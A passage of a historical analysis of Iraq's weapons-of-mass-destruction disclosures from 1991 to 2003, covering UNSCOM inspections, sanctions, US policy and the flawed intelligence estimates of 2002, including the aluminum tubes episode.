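| Home-built Scud-type engines | Not declared | About 80 sets of major parts, most of them rejected as unfit |

Iraq had inflated the number of destroyed missiles to hide undeclared tests and its attempts to build its own missiles. It did not have six of the missiles it claimed to have destroyed in 1991. UNSCOM concluded that it had to re-examine everything Iraq had told it about the secret destruction.

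In its October report, UNSCOM wrote that it had to revise some earlier assessments and could no longer rule out that Iraq still held VX, chemicals for making it, or undeclared munitions. But nearly all the new information concerned work done before 1991. It showed that Iraq had made more VX than it had admitted, but not that any was left. In June, UNSCOM had been wrong about the history of Iraq's programs but right that no significant arsenal remained, as the ISG later found.

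UNSCOM's confidence in June had depended on that history. The inspectors had believed they knew roughly what Iraq had made, so they could tolerate not knowing where every piece had gone. They now knew that Iraq could hide an industrial VX program through four years of inspections. By December UNSCOM was calling a "definite and verifiable material balance" for missiles a fundamental requirement, only six months after it had told the Council that a complete accounting was impossible.

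Iraq was also still breaking the rules. Jordan had intercepted a large shipment of advanced missile components bound for Iraq, which denied trying to buy them. In October 1995 Iraq gave up 18 gyroscopic instruments for forbidden missiles without a good explanation for still having them. It also admitted that after the ceasefire it had run a secret project to turn surface-to-air missiles into longer-range weapons. Iraq had left this project out of the declaration of more than 2,500 pages that it submitted in November and called final.

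Iraqi officials added to the distrust by the way they answered questions. Ekéus complained that some denied all knowledge of a subject until his experts showed them evidence to the contrary. Iraq was handing over more documents than ever, including a junior engineer's diary about the destruction of chemical and biological bombs. But the inspectors had learned most from what Iraq had not meant to tell them, so they reasonably assumed that further pressure would reveal more.

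### What the CIA concluded in 2006

In *Misreading Intentions*, a secret January 2006 review of the inspection years, CIA analysts judged that Iraq's policy had changed in August 1995. Iraq's leaders feared what Kamil would reveal, the analysts wrote, and decided that they could no longer keep up widespread deception and large weapons programs under sanctions, so they turned to disclosure. The National Security Archive (2012), a research organization in Washington, got the paper declassified after waiting almost six years, with large parts blacked out.

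According to the paper, agency analysts had not spent enough time considering that Iraq might have changed its behavior and that its account by the end of 1995 might be "for the most part, accurate" (quoted in PJ Media, 2012). They had come to expect a pattern they called "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq lied until it was caught, gave up the minimum, and lied again. In passages that Time quoted, the analysts wrote that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" had seemed at the time to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal its programs.

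Analysts took the farm full of documents as evidence that Iraq had lied about its files for four years and was now giving up a selection of them, not as a sign that it had started to open them. A passage in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?* describes how Iraq's attempts to "close the books" only "reinvigorated the hunt for concealed WMD". Each disclosure brought Iraqi leaders more scrutiny, and they became more convinced that the inspections were political and would never lead to the end of sanctions.

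At the end of 1995 Iraq was still giving a false account of how much anthrax it had made, and its new missile declaration was incomplete, so anyone who thought then that Iraq was lying was correct. The error was to infer a hidden arsenal from the lies without asking what else officials might want to hide, such as an earlier lie, a foreign supplier, or a security service's files. The CIA's own explanation was that analysts had concentrated on finding weapons, Washington's main concern, and had thought too little about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect.

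The paper was written after the outcome of the search was known. In 1996 nobody outside Iraq could have shown that Iraq's new account was mostly true, and a more careful analyst might have concluded only that the evidence fitted both a mostly true account and continued concealment.

### The missing bombs

A dispute in July 1998 shows how a gap in the records could turn into a large estimate of missing weapons. A team from UNSCOM found a document at air force headquarters in Baghdad that listed the chemical munitions Iraq had used against Iran. Iraqi officials took it out of the chief inspector's hands, and the government kept it until November 2002, when it handed it over to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, explained to the Security Council in January 2003 how the estimate was calculated.

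Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the air force document indicated about 13,000. If the document and every other figure were right, about 6,500 of the bombs Iraq claimed to have used must still have existed when the war with Iran ended.

Blix estimated the agent in that many bombs at about 1,000 tonnes, or roughly 150 kilograms per bomb. This was about a quarter of all the chemical agent Iraq declared it had made since 1981. The estimate was the difference between two bomb totals multiplied by the amount of agent each bomb was assumed to hold, and nobody had seen or measured the agent itself.

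The gap proved that at least one of the figures was wrong, but not which one. If the document had left out some squadrons or some months of the war, the air force could have dropped the full 19,500, and no bombs would be missing. Iraq might also have made fewer bombs than it had declared. An official who no longer knew how many the air force had used could have subtracted the bombs left in 1991 from the number he thought the factories had made. Any mistake about production would then have carried over into the number reported as used against Iran.

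Even if the document was complete and Iraq did have 6,500 extra bombs in August 1988, that would be weak evidence that it still had them in 2003. The bombs would have had to survive the coalition's air campaign, Iraq's secret destruction in 1991 and the UN's destruction work, and then remain hidden for another decade. By then, only those filled with mustard might still have been potent.

Blix told the Council in January that it had to treat the quantities as unaccounted for. In February he used the same 1,000 tonnes as an example and warned, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that he could not exclude the possibility. The ISG found no large chemical stocks after the invasion, and 6,500 aircraft bombs would have filled many bunkers, so the figures were almost certainly wrong.

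Iraqi officials made the document look like proof of hidden weapons by seizing it from an inspector. Letting her keep it would also have caused Iraq trouble, because she would have found the same gap of 6,500 bombs four years earlier and UNSCOM would have asked Iraq to explain it.

### The cheater's dilemma

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this kind of trap the "cheater's dilemma" in a 2020 *International Security* article of that name. A government that has lied about its weapons has to decide how much to admit. Admitting more shows that its earlier declarations were false and gives inspectors new leads, but if it admits nothing, the inspectors keep asking and the sanctions continue. Either way the punishment lasts longer, even if the government has given up the weapons.

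After Iraq raised its figure for VX production from 260 kilograms to more than three tonnes, UNSCOM asked what had happened to the ingredients, which it estimated could have made more than 400 tonnes. Iraq had little evidence of how it had disposed of them. Iraq's admission about biological weapons also led the inspectors to ask which factories they now had to destroy, and Aziz asked Ekéus to put off the destruction for as long as possible.

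Saddam's government recorded many of its meetings, and US forces captured the tapes in 2003. They show the leadership arguing over the dilemma. On a tape from the spring of 1995, which ABC News broadcast in 2006, Kamil reviews what Iraq had told the UN about its weapons, imports and production, and tells Saddam, "None of this was correct." He advises against revealing more. The tape refutes Aziz's claim that Kamil had deceived the leadership, at least in Saddam's case.

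The later recordings differ in tone. In transcripts that the Associated Press described in 2006, Saddam interrupts one meeting to insist, "We don't have anything hidden!" At a meeting in 1996, he wonders whether the inspectors will roam Iraq for fifty years. He was speaking privately to his own ministers and had no obvious reason to mislead them. Together, the tapes fit the CIA's view that Iraq moved from deliberate lying to mostly truthful disclosure sometime in the second half of 1995.

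The regime's decision to disclose more did not guarantee that its officials would comply. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam had a principal-agent problem, in which one person, the principal, depends on others to carry out his wishes and cannot fully see what they do. The others in this case were the scientists, officers and security men who had hidden things for him. After years of punishing people for telling inspectors too much, the regime now wanted them to tell inspectors everything. An official who obeyed had to reveal that he had lied before, possibly to his own superiors, and could not be sure that the new policy would last.

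Some therefore said nothing, including Rihab Taha's staff, who did not disclose that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces. Even the men in charge had lost track of some equipment. Kamil told Zifferero that workers at a new project had dug up equipment from the magnetic enrichment program a few months before he fled, and that he had not known it existed. A major who had come to Jordan with him recalled two missile molds that had been on his farm until someone took them away in 1992.

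Because of these problems, the concealment that inspectors found in Iraq was not necessarily government policy. In June 1998 Amir Al Sa'adi (1998), in *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, used a version of this argument to defend Iraq before the Security Council. He blamed Kamil and "other individuals" for keeping documents and materials, and found it ironic that UNSCOM had responded to Iraq's decision to hand them over by creating a special section to investigate concealment. He was partly right, but the argument was also very convenient for Iraq. The order to save the documents in 1991 had come from above, and the security services had collected them. In 1998 inspectors could not easily tell whether an engineer was acting out of fear or following instructions.

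### Whether Saddam was bluffing

Another explanation of Iraq's behavior, which became popular after the invasion, was that Saddam wanted the world, and above all Iran, to suspect that he still had the weapons. On this view, he could not claim to have them while he was trying to get sanctions lifted, so he disarmed but left enough doubt to frighten his neighbors. The ISG came close to this position. It judged that he had tried to satisfy the UN while keeping some deterrent value from his old arsenal, mainly because of Iran, and that he never resolved the contradiction.

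Saddam seemed to confirm it in custody. In June 2004 he told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond if he kept the inspectors out. He thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where Iraq was most vulnerable. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed the gas attacks on the Kurds, was more direct with his captors. According to *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, al-Majid recalled a meeting at which Saddam said that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because that might encourage Israel to attack.

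This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Saddam's remark to Piro explains why he disliked inspections, but a ruler who fears Iran may want to hide the location of his air defenses, or the poor state of his army, without wanting anyone to believe he has nerve gas that doesn't exist. Al-Majid did describe something like a bluff, but he was a prisoner facing trial, he was recalling a conversation from years before, and the enemy in his story was Israel, not Iran.

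The captured records offer little support for the bluff theory. Braut-Hegghammer, who used them along with interviews of former Iraqi officials, found no sign of a deliberate policy of ambiguity. She found that Iraq's leaders struggled to decide how much to reveal and then to make their subordinates reveal it. The tapes of Saddam complaining that the inspections would never end are hard to explain if he wanted the suspicion to continue. Iraq also kept publicly denying that it had the weapons. Steve Coll, an American journalist who also drew on the recordings, argues in *The Achilles Trap* (2024) that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew the weapons were gone. If so, he would have seen the American accusations as a pretext and had little hope of fooling anyone by keeping silent.

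Fear of Iran explains some of what Iraq did in 1991. Smidovich had asked Kamil why Iraq at first destroyed all its biological weapons but kept some of its missiles and chemical weapons. Kamil replied that those were real weapons and that "our main worry was Iran". By the late 1990s Saddam may have been content to leave Iran unsure whether Iraq still had banned weapons, but it would be a mistake to explain Iraq's conduct in those years mainly as a plan to convince Iran that it did.

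### The fights over access

UNSCOM's search for hidden documents and launchers led it to the organizations that had hidden them, the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam. In 1996 Iraqi guards repeatedly held inspectors outside the two organizations' compounds. From the road, an inspector might see trucks leaving by another gate. The trucks could have been carrying weapons files or records of Saddam's movements, and the guards would have behaved the same way in either case.

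In June 1996 Ekéus agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, which limited how many inspectors could enter at first. The disputes continued under Richard Butler, who succeeded him in July 1997. That autumn Iraq expelled the American inspectors, and Butler withdrew nearly all the others until Russia negotiated their return. Iraq then refused to open eight presidential sites. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed with Iraq in Baghdad in February 1998 that diplomats would accompany the inspectors. They visited all eight sites in March and April and found no weapons, which was unsurprising because Iraq had had months of warning.

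Both sides had grounds for suspicion by this time. In June 1998 an American laboratory reported traces of broken-down VX on fragments of missile warheads, though Iraq had always denied putting VX in warheads. Tests in France and Switzerland did not settle the matter. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, which openly wanted Saddam out of power. In early 1999 Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used equipment installed for the inspections to listen to Iraqi military communications. Such spying gave Saddam's guards, who expected an assassination attempt or an air strike, good reason to keep inspectors away from the president's buildings.

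In August 1998 Aziz demanded that Butler certify Iraq's disarmament. Butler said he could not do so on the evidence he had, and Iraq halted his inspections but let monitoring of known sites continue. At the end of October it stopped all work with UNSCOM. It backed down two weeks later, with American air strikes about to begin, and the inspectors returned to test its cooperation once more. In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq had failed the test.

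The UN evacuated its inspectors, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq did not let UNSCOM back in. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, recalls in the CIA's in-house journal that the Security Council then spent a year debating what should replace it.

### What remained open

In January 1999 the Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to lead a panel on the state of Iraq's disarmament. The panel drew on the knowledge of UNSCOM and the IAEA. It reported in March that the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programs was gone, although important questions remained.

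The inspectors had accounted for all but two of Iraq's Soviet-made Scuds, but they still had doubts about home-built missiles and some of the warheads. The open questions about chemical weapons included VX and several hundred missing mustard shells. Iraq's account of its biological program had critical gaps, and the panel did not consider it reasonably complete.

The nuclear record was the clearest, because the IAEA had dismantled the program and accounted for its material. The agency still lacked some technical documents, a full account of the foreign help Iraq had received, and written proof that Iraq had abandoned the program, but it did not think these gaps prevented long-term monitoring.

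Amorim's panel noted that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to verify the disarmament of a whole country. The panel thought governments should decide how much uncertainty to accept. It recommended that the Council set up a stronger monitoring system, in which inspectors would keep investigating unanswered questions about the past while they watched the factories. It also warned that the risk of Iraq rebuilding its programs would grow while no inspectors were in the country. The Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999 to run such a system, but Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002.

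## Policies that fear of Iraq's weapons kept in place, 1991 to 2003

The UN Security Council cut off Iraq's trade in August 1990 to force its army out of Kuwait. After the army left, the Council kept the embargo and made disarmament the main condition for lifting the ban on Iraqi oil. Over the next twelve years the United States also flew patrols over Iraq, set the size of its armed forces partly to stop another Iraqi invasion, and vaccinated its troops against diseases that Iraq might use as weapons. American officials cited Iraq's weapons in support of most of these policies, but the policies had other purposes too, and some would probably have gone ahead even if Iraq had never had weapons of mass destruction.

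### Sanctions and Oil-for-Food

The embargo blocked nearly all trade except in food and medicine, and for six years Iraq could legally sell almost no oil. In 1991 the UN offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for relief supplies. Saddam objected to UN control of the money and accepted a version of the plan, called Oil-for-Food, only in 1996. The first oil flowed that December. Buyers paid into a UN account, and a committee of Security Council members reviewed what Iraq wanted to buy with the money.

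Fear of weapons slowed those reviews, because Iraq could hide orders for dual-use goods in long lists of humanitarian supplies. Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, complained to the UN Security Council that the committee had approved only 62 of 359 contracts for food and medicine (*Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 1997). He wrote that another 20 were on hold, all because of the United States, and blamed the sanctions for about a million deaths. Surveys after 2003 did not find the enormous rise in child deaths that such figures implied. But the embargo did impoverish Iraq, and by the late 1990s the policy was losing support abroad.

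Washington responded by easing the effects of the sanctions without lifting them. In *Videotaped Remarks on Expansion of United Nations Security Council Resolution 986*, President Bill Clinton (1998) backed a UN proposal to more than double the amount of oil Iraq could sell. The extra money helped Iraqi civilians but also Saddam. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Oil-for-Food rescued Iraq's economy from terminal decline, and the regime soon learned to collect kickbacks on the contracts. Between the early 1990s and 2003, the regime took in more than $11 billion outside the approved channels, mostly from trade agreements with other governments. By the end of 1999, Iraq had nearly escaped the sanctions in practice. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2000), the opening speaker complained that the United States had weakened both the sanctions and the inspections to get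 inspectors back into Iraq, but there were still none there.

The legal case for the oil ban depended almost entirely on Iraq's weapons, but the United States had other reasons for supporting it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright (1997), in *Policy Speech on Iraq*, told an audience at Georgetown University that most of Iraq's missiles were gone, that inspectors had dismantled its chemical and biological factories, and that its nuclear materials had left the country. She still wanted the sanctions to continue. Some of her reasons concerned weapons, including Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed all of them. Others were the security of Gulf oil and of America's allies in the region, missing Kuwaiti prisoners, support for terrorism, and Saddam's treatment of his own people.

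### The no-fly zones

The no-fly zones began as a response to Iraq's repression of Kurds and Shia, and at first had little to do with weapons of mass destruction. In April 1991, after Saddam's army crushed a Kurdish revolt and hundreds of thousands of people fled toward Turkey and Iran, the United States, Britain and France barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq. They added a southern zone in August 1992, when Iraqi forces were attacking Shia rebels and the people of the marshes. The Security Council had condemned the repression but had not explicitly authorized the zones, and governments disagreed about whether they were legal.

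The purpose of the southern zone soon widened. In August 1996, Saddam's troops helped one Kurdish faction capture the northern city of Irbil. Clinton responded by extending the southern zone up to the southern suburbs of Baghdad, which did not help the Kurds in Irbil. Albright said this had reduced the strategic threat from Iraq and shown that the United States would answer Iraqi misconduct "in a manner of our choosing".

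Defense Secretary William Perry gave the weapons as a further reason for the patrols. In a September 1996 television interview quoted by the Washington Institute, a think tank, he said that Saddam had not given up his ambitions, and that only the American forces in the region and the southern patrols offered "a way of controlling" Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear work. He overstated what the patrols could do. They could ground Iraqi bombers and helicopters and make it harder for Iraq to mass an army near Kuwait, but pilots could not tell whether a fermenter was being used to make biological weapons.

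After the four days of bombing in December 1998, Iraq began to challenge the no-fly zone patrols regularly, and American and British aircraft bombed its air defenses in return. By 1999 this had become a low-level air war. The inspectors were gone, so the patrols were one of the few ways the United States and Britain could still put pressure on Iraq. But the two countries still flew them mainly to protect the Kurds and contain Iraq's conventional forces, and both reasons would have applied even if Iraq had proved that it had disarmed.

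### Planning for two wars

In March 1990, five months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Senator Sam Nunn complained of a "threat blank" in the Pentagon's proposed $295 billion budget. The Soviet danger was fading, and he thought the Pentagon had not worked out what should replace it in American strategy. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was already planning a smaller military, which he called the Base Force. He thought it was the minimum the United States needed to remain a superpower, and it had to be able to win two regional wars at once, each about the size of the 1991 war against Iraq. The National Military Strategy of January 1992 centered American planning on regional wars, and the Clinton administration kept that approach in its 1993 review.

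The historian Maria Ryan argues in *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance* that Iraq supplied the threat Nunn had said was missing from defense planning. Planners took the Iraq of 1990 as their model of a regional enemy, although it was far stronger than any other candidate. Iraq spent $8.6 billion on defense that year, while Iran's budget for 1991 was $3.2 billion. South Korea had twice North Korea's population and sixteen times its economic output. Powell himself said in April 1991 that he would be "very surprised if another Iraq occurred". In Ryan's view, planning for two such enemies at once made sense mainly as a way to justify high force levels.

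Ryan argues more broadly that Iraq's role as the leading "rogue state" helped make Americans unreceptive to the evidence that it had disarmed. When Clinton explained the bombing of December 1998 to the public, he mentioned Iraq's nuclear program three times, years after the IAEA had dismantled it. Ryan considers defense budgets only part of the explanation, and also gives weight to oil and to both parties' wish to be rid of Saddam. She acknowledges that many records are still secret and could prove her wrong.

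The first part of her argument is largely convincing. The American military did need a new justification for its size, and Iraq provided one. But the military still shrank, from about 2.1 million people on active duty in 1990 to about 1.4 million a decade later. Iraq also remained a plausible enemy. In October 1994 it moved 80,000 troops toward Kuwait, and the United States had to rush forces to the Gulf.

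The link between the budget and the belief in hidden weapons is much weaker. The planners needed an enemy with tanks and a neighbor worth defending. Iraq with a large army but no anthrax would have met that need almost as well, so they had little stake in whether UNSCOM closed its files. People with no interest in the Pentagon's budget had the same suspicions. Albright reported in 1997 that Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, thought it highly likely that Iraq still had a working Scud force. By 2000 he was saying that Iraq had no large quantities of weapons but wanted to keep the ability to make them. Iraq's lies, which UNSCOM had exposed in 1995, explain the earlier suspicions better than a budget dispute in Washington does.

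Ryan's argument helps more to explain why so few American officials went back and checked. In the 1990s, an official who suggested that Iraq had mostly disarmed would have been questioning the defense plan, Congress and the president's stated policy without any proof, while one who overstated the threat was agreeing with all three.

### Anthrax and smallpox vaccination

Two campaigns to vaccinate American troops against anthrax depended more directly on fear of weapons. During the 1991 war, about 150,000 troops received the vaccine. In December 1997, a month after Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors, Defense Secretary William Cohen announced a plan to vaccinate the entire military, about 2.4 million active and reserve troops, with six shots each over eighteen months. The shots began in March 1998 with forces in the Gulf.

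Iraq was the most urgent reason for the anthrax vaccinations, though not the only one. The Pentagon believed that several other countries had or were developing biological weapons, and troops in South Korea were also among the first to be vaccinated. The fear of Iraqi anthrax was reasonable, since Iraq had put it into bombs and warheads and was still lying about how much it had made. Several hundred service members refused the shots, and the only manufacturer could not get approval for its renovated plant until January 2002. By 2001 the Pentagon had cut vaccinations back to a small number of troops. It expanded them again in 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States. Investigators later found that the anthrax in the letters was a strain from an American laboratory.

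The case for smallpox vaccination was much weaker. The disease no longer existed in nature, and the only acknowledged stocks of the virus were in the United States and Russia. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's biological weapons program, but the ISG later found no evidence that Iraq had the virus. On 13 December 2002, when an invasion looked likely, President George W. Bush announced that the military would vaccinate about 500,000 of its people. The government would also offer the vaccine to roughly 500,000 health workers, and then to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers in all. Bush named no country and said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

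The military, which could order vaccination, had vaccinated more than 450,000 people against smallpox by the end of May 2003. Fewer than 40,000 civilians ever volunteered, less than a tenth of the number planned for the first stage. Hospital staff were weighing the vaccine's known dangers, including rare but serious complications, against a disease that nobody had caught for a quarter of a century. In March 2003 doctors began to report heart inflammation in people who had received the vaccine, and Congress did not pass a compensation law until April. Some health workers may have thought Iraq had smallpox but judged an attack on their own city too unlikely to justify the shot.

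Neither vaccination campaign would have made sense as a way to protect the Kurds or remove Saddam. Proof that Iraq had no biological weapons would have weakened the case for vaccination but not ended it, because other countries and terrorist groups might also have used these diseases.

### What Iraq stood to gain from proof

The United States wanted Saddam gone from the start. *Iraq Sanctions*, a list of official statements compiled by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American advocacy group, quotes a May 1991 statement by Secretary of State James Baker opposing any relaxation of sanctions while Saddam was in power. In 1992 the CIA hired a public relations firm under a $100 million contract to help create the conditions for his removal. It later sponsored two plots by Iraqi exiles. The first, an uprising in March 1995, failed; the CIA had withdrawn its support just before it began. Iraqi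 intelligence infiltrated the second, a coup planned for June 1996.

That second plot also affected the inspections. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector whose account Ryan cites, wrote that an inspection team in June 1996 included nine CIA agents and tried to enter a Special Republican Guard site. Iraqi officials believed that officers from the units UNSCOM wanted to inspect were about to join the coup. Ritter's suspicion that the agents were part of the plot remains unproven, but the Iraqi officials' belief gave them good reason to refuse the inspectors entry, whatever the site contained.

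American officials had usually said in public that Iraq could end the sanctions by obeying the UN. Albright's speech of March 1997 made this much less believable, because by its reasoning Saddam Hussein could never qualify. She rejected some governments' view that sanctions should be lifted once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq first had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every Council resolution, she said, and "the evidence is overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful".

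Hamdoon replied the next day by quoting paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, which made the end of the oil ban depend on disarmament, not on Saddam's intentions. He was right about the text, but this was of little practical use because the Council had to agree that disarmament was complete, and the United States had a veto.

The message became more confused that November. On the 12th, Clinton said in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1997) that sanctions would stay "until Iraq cooperates". Two days later, after the American inspectors had left Iraq, he said in *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico* (Clinton, 1997) that Saddam had ensured sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". But in the same answer he again tied them to Iraq being "out of compliance", so the remark was probably more rhetoric than a new policy. When reporters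 pressed Clinton's spokesman about it that afternoon, in the *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1997), he denied that Saddam's removal had become a condition for lifting sanctions, but he also called the conditions "a moot point when it comes to Saddam Hussein".

A year later Congress removed much of the ambiguity with the *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* (1998), which Clinton signed on 31 October. The act declared that the United States should support efforts "to remove the regime headed by Saddam Hussein". It allowed the president to give Iraqi opposition groups up to $97 million in military equipment and training, but it did not authorize an invasion. Only four of the twelve findings that Congress listed as grounds concerned Iraq's disarmament duties and its treatment of inspectors. Most of the others were about wars, massacres, troop movements and an attempt to assassinate the first President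 Bush. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Clinton administration carried out the law without much enthusiasm. But two weeks after signing it, Clinton said in *Remarks on the Situation in Iraq and an Exchange With Reporters* (1998) that the best long-term answer was "a new government" in Baghdad. In the same speech he announced that Iraq had agreed to let the inspectors return.

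The American statements deepened the cheater's dilemma that Braut-Hegghammer describes, by suggesting that even a complete and honest account might bring no relief. Such an account would still have exposed the security services and led inspectors to equipment that Iraq wanted to keep, so Iraq had less reason to give one. Every question it left unanswered gave Washington another argument for keeping the sanctions.

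Tariq Aziz described Iraq's choice to Charles Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy chairman, as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspections". According to Duelfer's memoir, quoted by Ryan, Aziz offered inspectors complete access anywhere in Iraq for six months in August 1998. If they found no weapons material, UNSCOM would have to declare Iraq in compliance. UNSCOM did not seriously consider the offer because it looked like a trick to divide the Council, and it may have been one. The offer would also have shifted the burden of proof from Iraq to the inspectors, and six months of finding nothing would not have settled what had happened to the anthrax. But Aziz evidently still wanted a clean report, since it would have forced the other Council members to confront the sanctions question and left the United States to defend sanctions almost alone.

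American policy therefore explains only part of Iraq's behavior. It cannot explain why Iraq started hiding weapons in April 1991, and Iraq made its largest disclosures in 1995, when Washington was already known to want Saddam out. The sanctions also still gave Saddam a reason not to rearm, even if he had little to gain from proving that he had disarmed. The ISG judged that he avoided restarting his weapons programs because discovery would have undone his progress in wearing the sanctions down. After Oil-for-Food began, he expected the sanctions to become a "paper tiger" whatever the inspectors concluded.

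Albright defended the sanctions partly by warning that an Iraq free of "sanctions and scrutiny" would resume its old programs. But the Security Council had always meant monitoring to outlast the sanctions. In a Taipei Times article (2004), Demetrius Perricos, by then the UN's chief weapons inspector, complained about the common assumption that Saddam would have been free to do as he liked once sanctions ended: "By the council's own resolutions that wasn't so." American officials could fairly answer that Iraq had stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's monitors in October 1998, while still under sanctions, and might have done so again once sanctions were lifted and it had less to fear.

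### After Saddam's fall

The air patrols and trade sanctions ended because Saddam had fallen. The patrols stopped within weeks of the invasion, and on 22 May 2003 the Security Council lifted the sanctions and gave Oil-for-Food six months to close down. American teams were still searching Iraq for weapons then, and many officials still expected them to find some. The Iraq Survey Group did not publish its main report until October 2004.

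The other policies changed on separate schedules. The Pentagon had already loosened the two-war standard in September 2001 by planning to win one war outright while stopping the enemy in the other. It kept versions of that standard until 2012, with North Korea and Iran as the likely opponents. Civilian smallpox vaccination had stalled by the summer of 2003 for lack of volunteers, but the military went on vaccinating troops for years. A federal judge halted compulsory anthrax shots three weeks after the ISG's report came out, but for an unrelated reason: he found that regulators had approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax without proper public comment. The Pentagon offered the shots to volunteers from 2005, and in 2006 it announced that they would again be compulsory for troops going to the Middle East and South Korea.

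The Security Council did not close UNMOVIC until June 2007, and it kept the weapons restrictions of Resolution 687 in force until December 2010.

None of the five main policies ended because investigators had shown that the weapons were gone. This is weaker evidence of inertia than it may seem, because the two policies aimed most directly at Iraq ended before the ISG reported, so nobody had to decide whether to keep them once the facts were known. Albright's speech and the law of 1998 suggest that if inspectors had proved Iraq's disarmament with Saddam still in power, the United States would have fought to keep the sanctions, probably with fewer allies each year, but this is a matter of judgment.

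## 1998 to 2002: estimates made without inspectors

When the UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the US intelligence agencies lost one of their main sources of information about its weapons. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, and the CIA had no agents of its own in Iraq assigned to the weapons programs. According to the WMD Commission, by 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi agents of any kind.

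At first, US intelligence agencies were fairly open about how little they knew. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a nuclear weapon once it had a serious centrifuge program, but in 1997 they wrote that they could not tell whether it had started one. In 1999 they still had no specific evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work, and noted only that it had more opportunity to do so with the inspectors gone. The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002 was much firmer. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, while Congress was preparing to vote on the use of force.

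| Subject | 1999 to 2001 | October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward restarting its program | Most agencies: Iraq was restarting its program and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade |
| Biological | One source suggested that Iraq had made agents, but the agencies could not confirm it | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants, and most of the program was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war |
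| Chemical | Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of agent; no evidence of large-scale production | Iraq had resumed production and probably had 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year |

The later wording comes from *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), which the government declassified after the invasion. The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in the nuclear judgment. But they also wrote in the opening paragraph, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs."

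Intelligence analysts learned very little during this period. Most of the change in their estimate came from a shipment of aluminum tubes, one Iraqi refugee's stories, and satellite photographs of trucks. A set of papers about uranium from Niger mattered less to the estimate than to the public argument for war.

### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy. They got samples after foreign authorities seized a shipment. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq most likely wanted to use the tubes as rotors in centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were casings for artillery rockets. The CIA called the purchase "compelling evidence" that Iraq had revived its enrichment program, and most of the other agencies agreed.

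The rocket explanation was easy to check. Iraq had an 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81, copied from the Italian Medusa. In 1996 it had told the IAEA that it used the same alloy for the casings. The tubes it was now ordering matched the old ones in every dimension, including wall thickness. Fourteen other countries, among them Russia and Switzerland, had made rockets from the alloy.

The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's experts on conventional weapons, nevertheless thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. The center's opinion made the CIA more confident in its own. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, but the agency refused because it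 had already decided that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges.

The Energy Department's laboratory at Oak Ridge found that centrifuges made with the aluminum tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. The carbon-fiber centrifuge that Iraq had built before the 1991 war had four to five times the capacity. With the aluminum tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) thought the size of the order suggested that the tubes were for rockets.

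The CIA's best argument was that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. The only centrifuges Iraq had made without much foreign help used old designs with thick aluminum rotors. This was a fair point, but the inventor of one of those designs had never got it to work beyond a pilot plant. The Energy Department also considered the walls of the new tubes too thick. CIA contractors tried to settle part of the argument by spinning the tubes at centrifuge speeds. Their initial results, in January 2003, suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA blamed the test equipment and the contractors issued a correction, but the Energy Department did not believe it.

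In the NIE, the agencies also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted the tubes. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar tube with looser tolerances.

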